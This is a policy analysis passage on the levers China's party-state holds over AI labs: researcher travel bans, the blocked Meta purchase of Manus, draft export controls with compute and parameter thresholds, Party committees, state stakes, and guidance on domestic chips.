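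Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), an English translation with the Chinese text, shows how much discretion officials have over travel bans. The technology clause in Article 4 sets no time limit, while bans for the article's other offences, such as obtaining travel documents by fraud, last between six months and three years. Article 6 entitles a barred person to written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge the decision. Officials can withhold that notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher could first learn of the ban at the airport.

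The words "may endanger" also let officials act early. A Chinese columnist quoted in Asia Times (2026) reads them to mean that the authorities will take precautions rather than wait for harm. Song and Guan advise technology firms to consider whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as a cross-border transfer of controlled technology. An engineer who explains a training method over dinner at a conference might therefore be making such a transfer.

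Even so, the regulation doesn't fit the reported list. It applies to people who have broken a rule, and Song and Guan conclude that officials may not use it against someone solely because of their occupation or employer. The people on the list need permission because their work is important, and the reports mention no wrongdoing. Article 12(5) of the older Exit and Entry Administration Law fits better, because it lets central authorities bar any citizen whose departure may endanger national security or interests. It is unknown whether officials rely on it for the list.

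The immigration agency told state media that the regulation would not restrict normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), while AsiaOne's *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) attributes the rules partly to growing government concern about technology exports. Both accounts could be right, since few travellers handle controlled technology. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company, looked for implementing rules and reported uses of the technology clause, and had found neither by 6 November. For now, the unpublished list seems to affect more AI researchers than the published regulation.

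### What officials are afraid of

The Wall Street Journal reported that the original warnings arose from fears that AI experts might leak sensitive information abroad, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, and that foreign authorities might detain an executive as leverage in a dispute with Beijing.

China probably also wants to stop foreign companies from recruiting its AI experts. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that American companies were offering salaries in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so it was hardly surprising that China wanted to keep its people. The authorities had also reportedly barred two co-founders of the start-up Manus from leaving China while investigating its sale to Meta, although Bloomberg's sources said that the wider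 travel limits were not necessarily linked to that case.

The form of the limits gives some indication that officials now worry most about losing people to foreign employers. Fear of detention explains a warning about the United States and its allies, but not a requirement to get permission for any trip abroad. An engineer is unlikely to be used as a bargaining chip in most countries, but could meet a recruiter almost anywhere. The extension to families points even more strongly to fear of emigration. An executive whose children are still in Hangzhou is likely to come home, while one who has taken the whole family on holiday can accept a job and stay. If officials worried only about what people said at conferences, they would have less reason to restrict spouses and children.

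Restricting researchers' travel can protect the knowledge needed to make the next model, even when labs such as DeepSeek give their current models away. Much of that knowledge is in the heads of the staff, who remember which experiments failed, how they cleaned the data and what went wrong when thousands of chips had to work together. A foreign lab can't get this from a model's weights, but it can get a good deal of it by hiring a senior engineer.

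None of these motives concerns the danger of the technology. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, says the aim is to protect trade secrets as China competes harder with the United States. The limits are therefore not evidence that the leadership wants labs to slow down. They fit better with a government that wants its labs to succeed and worries about losing the people they need.

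### What a hold over individuals can do

Travel is easy to police because everyone who leaves legally has to pass a border check. Officers can stop almost any listed person who tries to leave without permission, so the chance of detection is close to 1, whereas detection was the weak point in controlling training runs. Border checks don't help the state control those runs, because an officer learns where an engineer is going but not what the engineer's lab is training.

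Drawing up the list may be more useful. To decide who is critically important, officials have to find out who does the important work at each lab, and a government that wanted to monitor dangerous research would need the same names. The permission requirement also lets officials threaten people personally. A founder may care little about a fine that the company pays, but a lot about being able to visit investors or take the children abroad. Officials could use this to influence almost any decision a lab makes, including a release date, though the reports don't describe them doing so.

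The limits could also make an order to stop harder to escape. In the earlier example with fines, a lab held back if the expected fine pF was more than 1. Suppose now that a lab that gets caught can move its core team abroad and carry on, at a cost m. It will never lose more than m, however large the fine, so the condition for holding back becomes

p × min(F, m) > 1.

With the earlier fine of 3 and a 0.5 probability of getting caught, the lab holds back if it can't move. If it can avoid the fine by moving at a cost of 1.5, its expected loss falls to 0.75 and it races. The state can raise the cost of moving above 3 by keeping the core team in the country, which makes the fine a full deterrent again. Moving is a real possibility, since Manus relocated from China to Singapore before Meta bought it.

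This helps only if the government first decides to order a stop. Until then, the travel limits do not slow work inside China and may speed it up. An engineer who can't take a job in California stays available to Chinese labs and can still move between them, carrying knowledge from one to the next. The limits may slow American labs a little by depriving them of recruits, but that would not restrain anyone in China.

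The travel limits may stop only a small number of people from leaving. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States had already fallen by 89% since 2017. That figure isn't specific to Chinese researchers, but it suggests that fewer people were leaving for American labs even before officials began requiring permission.

### Leaving early and losing contact

The limits may also drive some people away. Bloomberg says that engineers with global ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad earlier in their careers. Because officials select people for their importance, it is safest to leave before becoming prominent. A doctoral student with offers from DeepSeek and a foreign lab now has to consider that doing well at DeepSeek could mean asking permission for every later trip, perhaps for a spouse and children too. For this reason, heise online's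 *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* warns that the policy could have the opposite of its intended effect.

Researchers who are already abroad face a similar choice about going back. Walsh said that China had done a "very good job" of attracting AI talent home in recent years, but that the trips home might now be "one way journeys". The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* cites the nuclear scientists Yao Tongbin and Deng Jiaxian, who returned after 1949 and faced persecution in the Cultural Revolution. It also cites Song-Chun Zhu, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a lavishly funded institute in Beijing after feeling sidelined and under suspicion in America. His case is a reason to doubt that many people will stay away, since money, colleagues and computing power may matter more to many researchers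 than the freedom to travel.

Listed researchers can't easily leave, so the policy keeps experienced people in China immediately. Any loss of students and returning scientists would build up over years and be hard to separate from the effects of American visa rules or Chinese salaries. Labs will probably have more senior staff over the next few years than they would have had otherwise, and those years matter most if AI keeps advancing at its present speed.

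Contact with foreign researchers is likely to suffer sooner. The Next Web notes that the limits complicate international collaboration, long a strength of Chinese academic work on AI. People who study how to keep AI under human control have particular reasons to meet in person. They may want to discuss a model that deceived its testers, or whether a rival lab takes the problem seriously, and these subjects are awkward to raise in an email that a company or government might read. A lab that knows nothing about its foreign rivals' precautions has less reason to slow down to take its own.

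Papers and video calls are still possible, and foreigners can travel to China. Official meetings may also continue. On 27 September 2026, the day before Bloomberg's report about families, Newtalk reported in a headline that China and the United States were starting a dialogue on superintelligence. But if Chinese experts need permission to attend such meetings abroad, officials can choose who goes, and a researcher who needs their approval for the next trip may be careful about what to say. The published accounts don't identify any safety researcher whom officials have kept at home. Because officials approve each trip separately, they could let safety specialists attend a workshop in Singapore while refusing the engineers who train the models, although the most useful person to send might do both jobs.

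## Control over foreign ownership, investment and technology exports

Even if engineers stay in China, a foreign company could buy their employer or acquire the technology they have built. The party-state therefore also controls foreign takeovers, foreign investment and technology exports. Its best-known intervention of this kind was against Manus, a start-up that had already left China.

### The Manus takeover

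The company Manus became known for its AI agent, a program that can plan a task and carry it out over many steps, rather than for training its own large models. The agent attracted a lot of attention in the spring of 2025, and that summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, as 荣 (2026) recounts in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. In December Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion and build the technology into products such as its Meta AI assistant.

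Within two weeks of the news, several Chinese ministries began a joint investigation. The reported ban on two of the co-founders leaving China dates from this investigation. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, part of the planning agency NDRC, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the deal and was independent again.

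The Chinese state therefore stopped a deal that two willing companies wanted, although one had its headquarters in Singapore and the other in California. It could probably do this because the Manus team had developed the technology in China and the founders were still within its reach. A buyer gains little from a start-up whose founders can't leave the country. 荣 describes the Singapore company as a shell for selling the technology to an American giant. A research institute at Fudan University criticised this as "bathing-style" expansion, in which a company washes off its Chinese origins before going abroad.

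Stopping dangerous research would be harder than blocking Meta's takeover of Manus. Meta announced the takeover, so officials didn't have to discover it. The parties to a takeover can also return the shares and the money, but nobody can recover a model's weights once people have copied them. Even so, officials took about four months to prohibit the deal, and Manus took about four more to announce that it was over. Ending the deal also can't erase anything Meta's engineers learned about Manus's methods in the meantime.

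The order doesn't count as restraint either. 荣 treats it as a defence of China's "technological sovereignty", and nothing in that account suggests officials thought the agent was dangerous. Manus could keep improving the agent as long as it did so under its own ownership.

### American money and Chinese companies abroad

Leading labs reportedly also need official approval before they accept American capital. This gives officials some influence when a lab is raising money to buy computing power. In principle, officials could approve an investment only if the lab agreed to slow down or accept inspections.

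Limits on American investment would slow only a lab that couldn't raise money elsewhere, and in the autumn of 2026 the best-known labs could. 荣 reports that DeepSeek's latest funding round had grown to 100 billion yuan, and that Moonshot had finished its last private round before a planned listing in Hong Kong in early 2027. The limits may therefore do more to change who owns the labs than to slow them down. If state funds replace American investors, the state could gain board seats and more say over what the labs do, though Cheng and Lim's findings on minority stakes suggest that its influence would often be modest.

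Separate State Council rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. According to 荣, these rules mainly cover what companies do, such as moving operations or shares abroad, while the export rules define which technologies count as national assets. A company that wants to leave China may therefore have to satisfy both.

### The export catalogue and the summer meetings

China controls technology exports through two overlapping systems, according to *AI 企业出海（三）*, a guide for AI companies by 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026). One covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The other relies on a catalogue of technologies kept by MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology. Companies may not export anything on the catalogue's prohibited list and need a licence for anything on its restricted list. They can export other technologies freely but must register the contract,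 according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

The catalogue has often protected industries in which China is ahead. When the ministries added several battery-making technologies in July 2025, CSET took this as a sign that China was confident it led the world in them. The latest draft lists AI alongside solar power, an industry that China dominates.

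Officials began discussing the most advanced AI models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) in June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. MOFCOM led the closed-door talks, and the NDRC took part. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, but officials had not decided anything at that stage.

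The labs seem to have influenced the draft. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to the state broadcaster, reports that officials consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies before publishing it. Two lawyers who took part said that the AI entries kept changing to follow industry developments, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. A state-linked account has an interest in making the process look friendly to companies, but the draft does leave most of the labs' foreign business unrestricted.

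### Announcement No. 48

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published their proposal on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48. The announcement combines a draft catalogue with a registration duty that took effect the same day. The ministries want to add 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine (商务部, 2026). They would prohibit exports of 14 and require licences for the other 26. The public had until 15 November to comment.

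Until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with MOFCOM before exporting any technology on the draft list, including exports that they had started but not completed by 16 October. Three kinds of transaction count as exports for this purpose:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling intellectual property
- licensing technology from China for use abroad
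- selling the owner of technology in China, or control of that owner, to a foreign party

MOFCOM can add other cases by issuing a notice. The company has to identify itself and the recipient and give the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected value of the deal.

Some news coverage blurred the difference between the two measures, which the table lists separately. The headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, suggests that the restrictions were already in force.

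| | Export registration | Draft catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 16 October 2026 | Proposal, open for comment until 15 November |
| Main duty | Register before exporting any of the 40 technologies | Get a licence for 26 technologies and do not export the other 14 |
| Ends | When the revised catalogue takes effect | No end date, but the ministries can revise it |

The ministries don't appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposals on 2 November. China News Service reported that two government departments imposed export controls on some legged robots and related items at the end of November, but this was a separate measure.

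Under the interim arrangement, the announcement requires companies to register exports but doesn't mention approval. Read literally, it would let a company export a technology that the ministries intend to prohibit, as long as it registered first, but officials who saw the registration would probably find another way to stop the deal.

In answers to journalists published the same day, the ministry's spokesperson said that registration would help officials understand demand for technology exports, manage those exports better and prevent risks. Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so officials rely on the labs for information, much as they do when the CAC approves a chatbot.

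A start-up that tried to follow Manus today would probably have to deal with officials several times. The outbound investment rules could apply when it set up its Singapore parent company, and its best engineers might need permission to travel there. If its agent was advanced enough to be on the draft list, the company would have to register before transferring the intellectual property. A sale to Meta could require another registration and a security review. Under the final catalogue, the company would also need a licence to export the technology, or might be unable to export it at all. Officials would get an earlier warning than they did in 2025, when the technology had moved abroad months before the sale.

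### Which AI technologies are on the list

The draft restricts the core technology of a large model if the model meets any one of three tests, according to 荣:

- Its training took at least 10^26 calculations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The controls also cover a model of any size if its developer trained it on sensitive data and offers it as a service. Companies could not export a model trained on China's "core data" and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

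The draft restricts agent technology based on its performance. For example, it covers technology that can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on individual steps. It also covers systems in which at least 60 agents work together, and agents that can choose correctly among 200 or more outside tools, if they meet further targets for speed or accuracy. 荣 expects the rules to affect agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu when the companies transfer them abroad or install them on foreign machines.

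The ministries would prohibit exports of high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. They would also prohibit exports of AI technology for generating and altering malicious code, and require a licence to export AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. Other entries cover chip design and methods for connecting and managing clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, though companies could still sell finished chips abroad.

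The two entries on hacking come closest to a rule about dangerous abilities. The spokesperson said that criminals or other non-state groups could use such technology to attack sensitive systems, and that controls would help to keep AI "under human control". But general-purpose models can also write malicious code and find vulnerabilities. If officials applied the entries only to specialised tools, the best chatbots would be exempt. A broader reading could cover almost every leading model, and labs might then be unable to publish any of those models.

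### Estimating a model's training compute

Outsiders usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of calculations per active parameter for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

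N can be much smaller than the model's total size. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that each token passes through only part of it. It uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

The DeepSeek model's training compute was about one-thirtieth of the 10^26-operation threshold. DeepSeek would have needed to train it on about 450 trillion tokens to reach that threshold with the same number of active parameters. The model also has only about a third of the 2 trillion parameters needed to meet the size test.

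Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which exceeds the threshold in the size test regardless of its training compute. A hypothetical model of that size that used 50 billion parameters per token and trained on 40 trillion tokens would need 1.2 × 10^25 calculations, about an eighth of the 10^26 in the compute test. The size test may matter more for Chinese labs because a mixture-of-experts model can be very large without reaching the compute threshold.

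The table shows how the tests apply to five Chinese models. The details come from 荣, except for the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and the exact size of Kimi K3.

| Model | Parameters | Test that it meets | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | Neither size nor compute | Open |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top-ten rank | Open |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Open |
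| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | More than 2 trillion | Size | Open version available |
| Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 | More than 2 trillion | Size | Closed |

A lab could avoid the size test by keeping its model at 1.9 trillion parameters, and distillation could help it make that model strong without a huge training run. The ranking test would cover such a model if it was good enough. But rankings depend on which benchmarks people use, and outsiders can't easily rank a model they haven't tried. The two lawyers quoted by 玉渊谭天 were still waiting for clearer instructions on how to apply the rules.

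The tests also differ in how easily an official can check them. Anyone can count the parameters in a published file of weights, but they can't tell from the weights how much computation the lab used to train them. Officials would need the company's records or evidence from the data centre to establish that. A run of 10^26 calculations would at least be hard to hide. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second, would take about 290 days to complete it, compared with less than ten days to train DeepSeek-V3.

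### Selling access and giving models away

Even the most capable models would face few obstacles to reaching foreign users under the draft. What matters, the spokesperson explained, is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A lab with a restricted model would have these options:

- It could sell access through an API, a website, an app or online software without a licence.
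- It could offer a lightweight version that runs on the user's own device, also without a licence.
- It could run the model on its own cloud servers abroad with an automatic licence.
- It could publish the weights for anyone to download, again with an automatic licence.
- It would need an ordinary licence to install the full model on a foreign customer's machines.

The spokesperson said companies with automatic licences could export almost as soon as they declared the export. The controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) likewise reports that models already released are exempt and that future open releases can get automatic licences.

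These exceptions make the draft a poor safety measure. A lab can't recall published weights, so a government worried mainly about dangerous models would be strictest about open releases. The draft instead makes it easier to publish a leading model openly than to install a private copy for a foreign bank.

The spokesperson also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. This makes more sense for protecting a lead over competitors than for safety, because a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after better models overtake it. *Global Times' China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls (2026)* describes the controls' aim as protecting national security and preventing core technologies from leaving the country.

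Beijing also has diplomatic reasons to keep its models available abroad. The spokesperson promised extra help with exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and support for AI in developing countries. Strict limits on open models would make those promises harder to keep. Officials ended up much closer to light registration than to keeping the best models in China, two of the options reported in the summer.

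### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the first labs to use the new system. According to 玉渊谭天, both had registered by 23 October, a week after the announcement, and had then completed open-source releases and licensed technology for use abroad. The account didn't name the models or specify which steps each company took, and it published the news to calm fears that China was closing itself off. Still, the claim is specific enough that the companies could contradict it if it were false.

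The registrations show that two prominent labs were willing to notify the ministry under a rule that was only days old. They had little reason to refuse, since registering took a week at most, much less time than the average chatbot filing in Beijing. Neither lab had to give up a release, so their cooperation says little about what they would do if officials told them to withhold one.

China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) quotes Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics in Berlin, as saying that export control usually doesn't mean an export ban. In the same report, Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, warns that registration could affect cross-border investments and corporate deals as well as ordinary technology transfers. Registration could therefore matter much more for a lab seeking a foreign buyer than it did for DeepSeek and MiniMax.

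### From export rules to limits on training

The announcement is good evidence that the Chinese state can write rules for advanced models. The ministries set numerical thresholds for compute, size and performance, consulted the labs and required notice from the day of publication, all under existing trade law. A government that wanted to limit dangerous training could reuse much of this work. It could, for instance, require a lab to register before starting a training run of more than 10^26 calculations, and withhold permission until the lab passed safety tests.

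Under the present rules, a Chinese lab can train a model far above all three thresholds, use it internally and sell API access to foreigners without making an export that it has to register. Baidu could do this with a successor to ERNIE 5.0, and would need the CAC's approval only to launch it to the Chinese public.

The registration form would also do little to help officials find dangerous research or secret training in China, though it may help them catch secret transfers abroad. It covers the parties, the destination, the technology, its use and the price, and a lab submits it when it already has something to export.

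Export controls could still slow labs indirectly, because a lab that couldn't sell its model abroad would have less money for the next one and perhaps less reason to hurry. But the draft protects the main ways labs earn money and attention abroad, so this effect is likely to be small. 荣 even argues that clear red lines will let companies go all out within them.

Officials could change this without writing a new law. They could refuse an automatic licence for an open release, or classify a general-purpose model as prohibited hacking technology. Either step would be a real case of restraint if officials took it because of what the model could do and the lab had badly wanted to publish it. But it would only limit access abroad. The lab could still offer the model in China and train a more powerful one.

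## Party presence, official guidance and past crackdowns

Officials can also pressure a lab without using any published AI rule. They can work through Party members on its staff or a director on its board, or phone its founder, and a city can offer it cheap computing power. These methods can affect decisions a lab makes long before a launch or an export, such as which chips it trains on. They are also harder for outsiders to observe, and much of the evidence comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

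### Party committees in private firms

The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three full Party members, and the Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for its activities. The Party reported that 73% of private firms had a Party organisation at the end of 2017. A lab that hires from leading universities will probably have far more than three Party members, since the Party recruits strong students.

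The Party committee's powers depend on who owns the company. In a state-owned firm, it discusses major decisions before the board makes them. In a private firm, the Party constitution gives it a weaker role, which includes carrying out Party policy and seeing that the firm obeys the law, but not a veto over products or budgets. A committee chaired by a senior executive may follow management as much as supervise it.

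ByteDance already had a Party committee in April 2018, when regulators made the company close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app, for vulgar content. The founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly the next day and promised to strengthen Party work in the company and to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The committee had evidently not kept the app within limits the regulators would accept.

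A committee could be more useful as a source of information. Party members on a research team would know about a large training run, and one of them could report it to officials, which would raise p, the chance of detection in the earlier example with fines. But they are also employees, often with shares in the company, and there is no public case of a committee reporting a lab's research.

### One per cent and a seat on the board

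A "golden share" is a small state holding with special rights. In 2016, China's media regulator advised state groups taking such stakes to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023). In 2017, the CAC ordered online news providers to adopt these "special management" shares, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares*.

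On 30 April 2021, ByteDance sold 1% of a Chinese subsidiary, Beijing ByteDance Technology, to a company with three state owners, including the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The deal gave the state no stake in TikTok, according to TechNode's *Chinese government takes stakes in ByteDance* (2021). It did let the state appoint a director, and the state chose an official named Wu Shugang, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*.

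Around the end of 2022, a company under the CAC's investment fund bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba subsidiary. The subsidiary then appointed a director named Zhou Mo, which is also the name of a mid-level CAC official. Asia Fund Managers describes a similar deal in which the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of a unit of Youku, Alibaba's video service, and put one of its own executives on the board.

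Company registers document these shareholdings and directors, but not the CAC's motive in the Guangzhou deal. Unnamed people told the Financial Times that the aim was tighter control over content on Youku and a web browser. The rights the state received in many of the deals are also unclear. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang told Global Finance, in *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, that the stakes in ByteDance and the social media company Sina had let the government appoint a director, veto important decisions and have a more direct say over content.

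A director with a veto could in principle block a new data centre or ask what a training run was for. But the state took these stakes in media businesses, and a director has power only over the subsidiary whose board they sit on. A company could keep its chips, researchers and models in another subsidiary.

### State money and national plans

The state also invests in AI labs directly. MERICS lists a 60 billion yuan state-backed AI fund, which started in January 2025, and a 1 trillion yuan guidance fund for advanced technology, which the government was preparing in March 2025.

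DeepSeek took outside investment for the first time in June 2026, raising about 50 billion yuan. The founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control of the company's direction by putting in around 20 billion yuan, more than anyone else, according to Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. There had been speculation that a state semiconductor fund would lead the round. Liang had told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do anything that would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

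State investors supplied only 2% of that round but 27% of the next one, which raised 105.5 billion yuan in October. These figures come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology site 智东西 summarised in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Company records partly confirm them. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) found China Mobile, China Telecom and an entity under Citic Securities among the investors in a partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. If state investors supplied 27% of the partnership's money, their indirect share of DeepSeek from this round is about

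0.27 × 17.3% ≈ 4.7%.

That share is too small to outvote anyone, and it may carry no votes. In the first round, outside investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their votes and promise not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed earlier. Only the national AI development fund was exempt, and it kept a vote on a stake of about 0.25% (1 billion yuan in a company worth 400 billion). DeepSeek has not disclosed the terms of the second round.

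State investors might not want to slow DeepSeek down anyway. Their 27% share of the second round comes to about 28.5 billion yuan. If a pause in research cut the lab's value by a fifth, they would lose about 5.7 billion yuan on paper.

Cities and provinces subsidize computing power. In July 2025, for example, Shanghai announced 600 million yuan in vouchers that companies could spend on computing. A small start-up might depend on such help and have to listen to the officials who grant it. DeepSeek raised more than 150 billion yuan in one year, so it doesn't depend on these subsidies or have to listen to officials to get them.

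National plans set out what local officials should support. The AI Plus plan sets a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. A lab can contribute to these adoption targets with almost any good model. The plan gives every city a reason to want more AI companies, but it gives labs very little direction. It does not specify how large DeepSeek's next model should be or when to release it.

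### Summonses and instructions

When Chinese regulators want something specific from a company, they often summon its managers to a meeting, called a *yuetan*, where they tell them what is wrong and expect them to fix it. On 2 November 2020, four financial regulators summoned Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, and two executives of Ant, the payments company Ma controlled. Regulators announced that meeting, but they can also give guidance privately, by phone or through an industry association.

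A company that ignores guidance may not be breaking any law, but it has to consider how officials might respond. The CAC also approves its chatbots, and other offices decide whether it can import chips or whether its founder can travel. Officials can issue guidance quickly and withdraw it easily, and they don't have to defend it in public. These features also make it hard to find out what officials asked for, or whether a company acted because of the request.

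### From instruction to result: Chinese chips

Pressure to use Chinese chips is the best-reported case of guidance to an AI lab. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of chips from the American company Nvidia, according to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025) summarises the newspaper's account.

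DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips and ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but they could not complete a successful training run, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Huawei's for inference (running the finished model to answer users). By August the release was late. TrendForce (2025) reported that the two companies were still working to get the model running on Ascend chips.

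Most articles on the delay repeat the Financial Times. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, gives some separate support. It states in the firm's own name that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. SemiAnalysis had made the same claim in an earlier article. The delay is therefore fairly credible, but the evidence that officials encouraged DeepSeek to use the chips comes mainly from the newspaper's three sources. DeepSeek may also have had its own reasons to try them, since American export limits made the supply of Nvidia chips uncertain.

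If the account is right, official guidance delayed DeepSeek, a leading lab, by several months, which is evidence of state direction. But DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for its most important work, and there is no report that anyone punished it. Officials could apparently get the lab to try an alternative to Nvidia, but not to accept a worse model.

Officials also pressed other companies. In 2025 the government reviewed the security of Nvidia's processors and urged AI companies to buy Chinese ones in the meantime, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. This had limited effect, as the research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still supplied 34% of the AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. That October, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia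 card, at a total list price above $35 billion (ChinaTechNews' *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says (1)* (2026)).

Some local governments also departed from Beijing's guidance. In November 2025, Reuters reported from unnamed sources that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese chips. A year later, Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan that relied on restricted Nvidia processors. Local government-backed ventures and universities were among the buyers, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). Thousands of the chips were expected to be installed at one site in Gansu by the end of 2026, but it is unclear whether they arrived. According to the Financial Times, Gansu was also among the provinces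 that had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres with Chinese chips.

These documents are better evidence than anonymous accounts because the buyers wrote them for their own purposes. They don't prove that every project broke an instruction, since the total covers buildings and power systems as well as chips, and some projects were only planned.

Officials had much more success when they controlled imports. In July 2026 they told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some Nvidia H200 chips but had to say how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 in August (Moon, 2026, in *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). By early November about 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong because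 Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to the Russian site ServerNews in *Таможня не даёт добро* (2026), citing Reuters.

The difference in computing power is enormous. At the speed assumed earlier for a training cluster, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to perform the 10^26 calculations in the draft export rules. If one company could run all 600,000 together, they would take about

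10^26 ÷ (600,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 420,000 seconds,

or just under five days.

Beijing was therefore already keeping a great deal of computing power away from its own labs. This doesn't count as restraint, because it wasn't a response to the danger of the models. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought that Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Labs could also get around the limits by training on chips in foreign data centres. Most of the chips that each company could buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

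By December 2026 the big companies were moving money to Chinese chip suppliers, but mainly because of new American limits on the computing power they rented abroad. Nearly two years after officials began urging DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, Tencent had still planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and was now considering moving up to half its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers. These figures come from unnamed sources in ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). They also said that Chinese factories could not meet the demand, so even a company that wanted to follow the guidance completely might have been unable to.

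### The crackdown of 2020 to 2022

On chips, officials asked companies to do something they found costly, but officials can also force companies to comply, as the crackdown on internet companies showed. Between late 2020 and 2022, regulators took action against some of the richest private firms in China, several of which now own AI labs.

| Target | What officials did | Later easing |
|---|---|---|
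| Ant | Halted a share sale of about $34 billion on 3 November 2020, two days before trading was due to start | Fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan in July 2023 and said that most of its problems were resolved |
| Alibaba | Fined it 18.2 billion yuan on 10 April 2021 for making merchants sell only on its sites | Declared in August 2024 that it had corrected its conduct |
| Didi | Ordered its app out of app stores on 4 July 2021 and fined it 8.0 billion yuan on 21 July 2022 | Let it register new users again in January 2023 |
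| Video game companies | Approved no new games from late July 2021 | Approved 45 games on 11 April 2022 |

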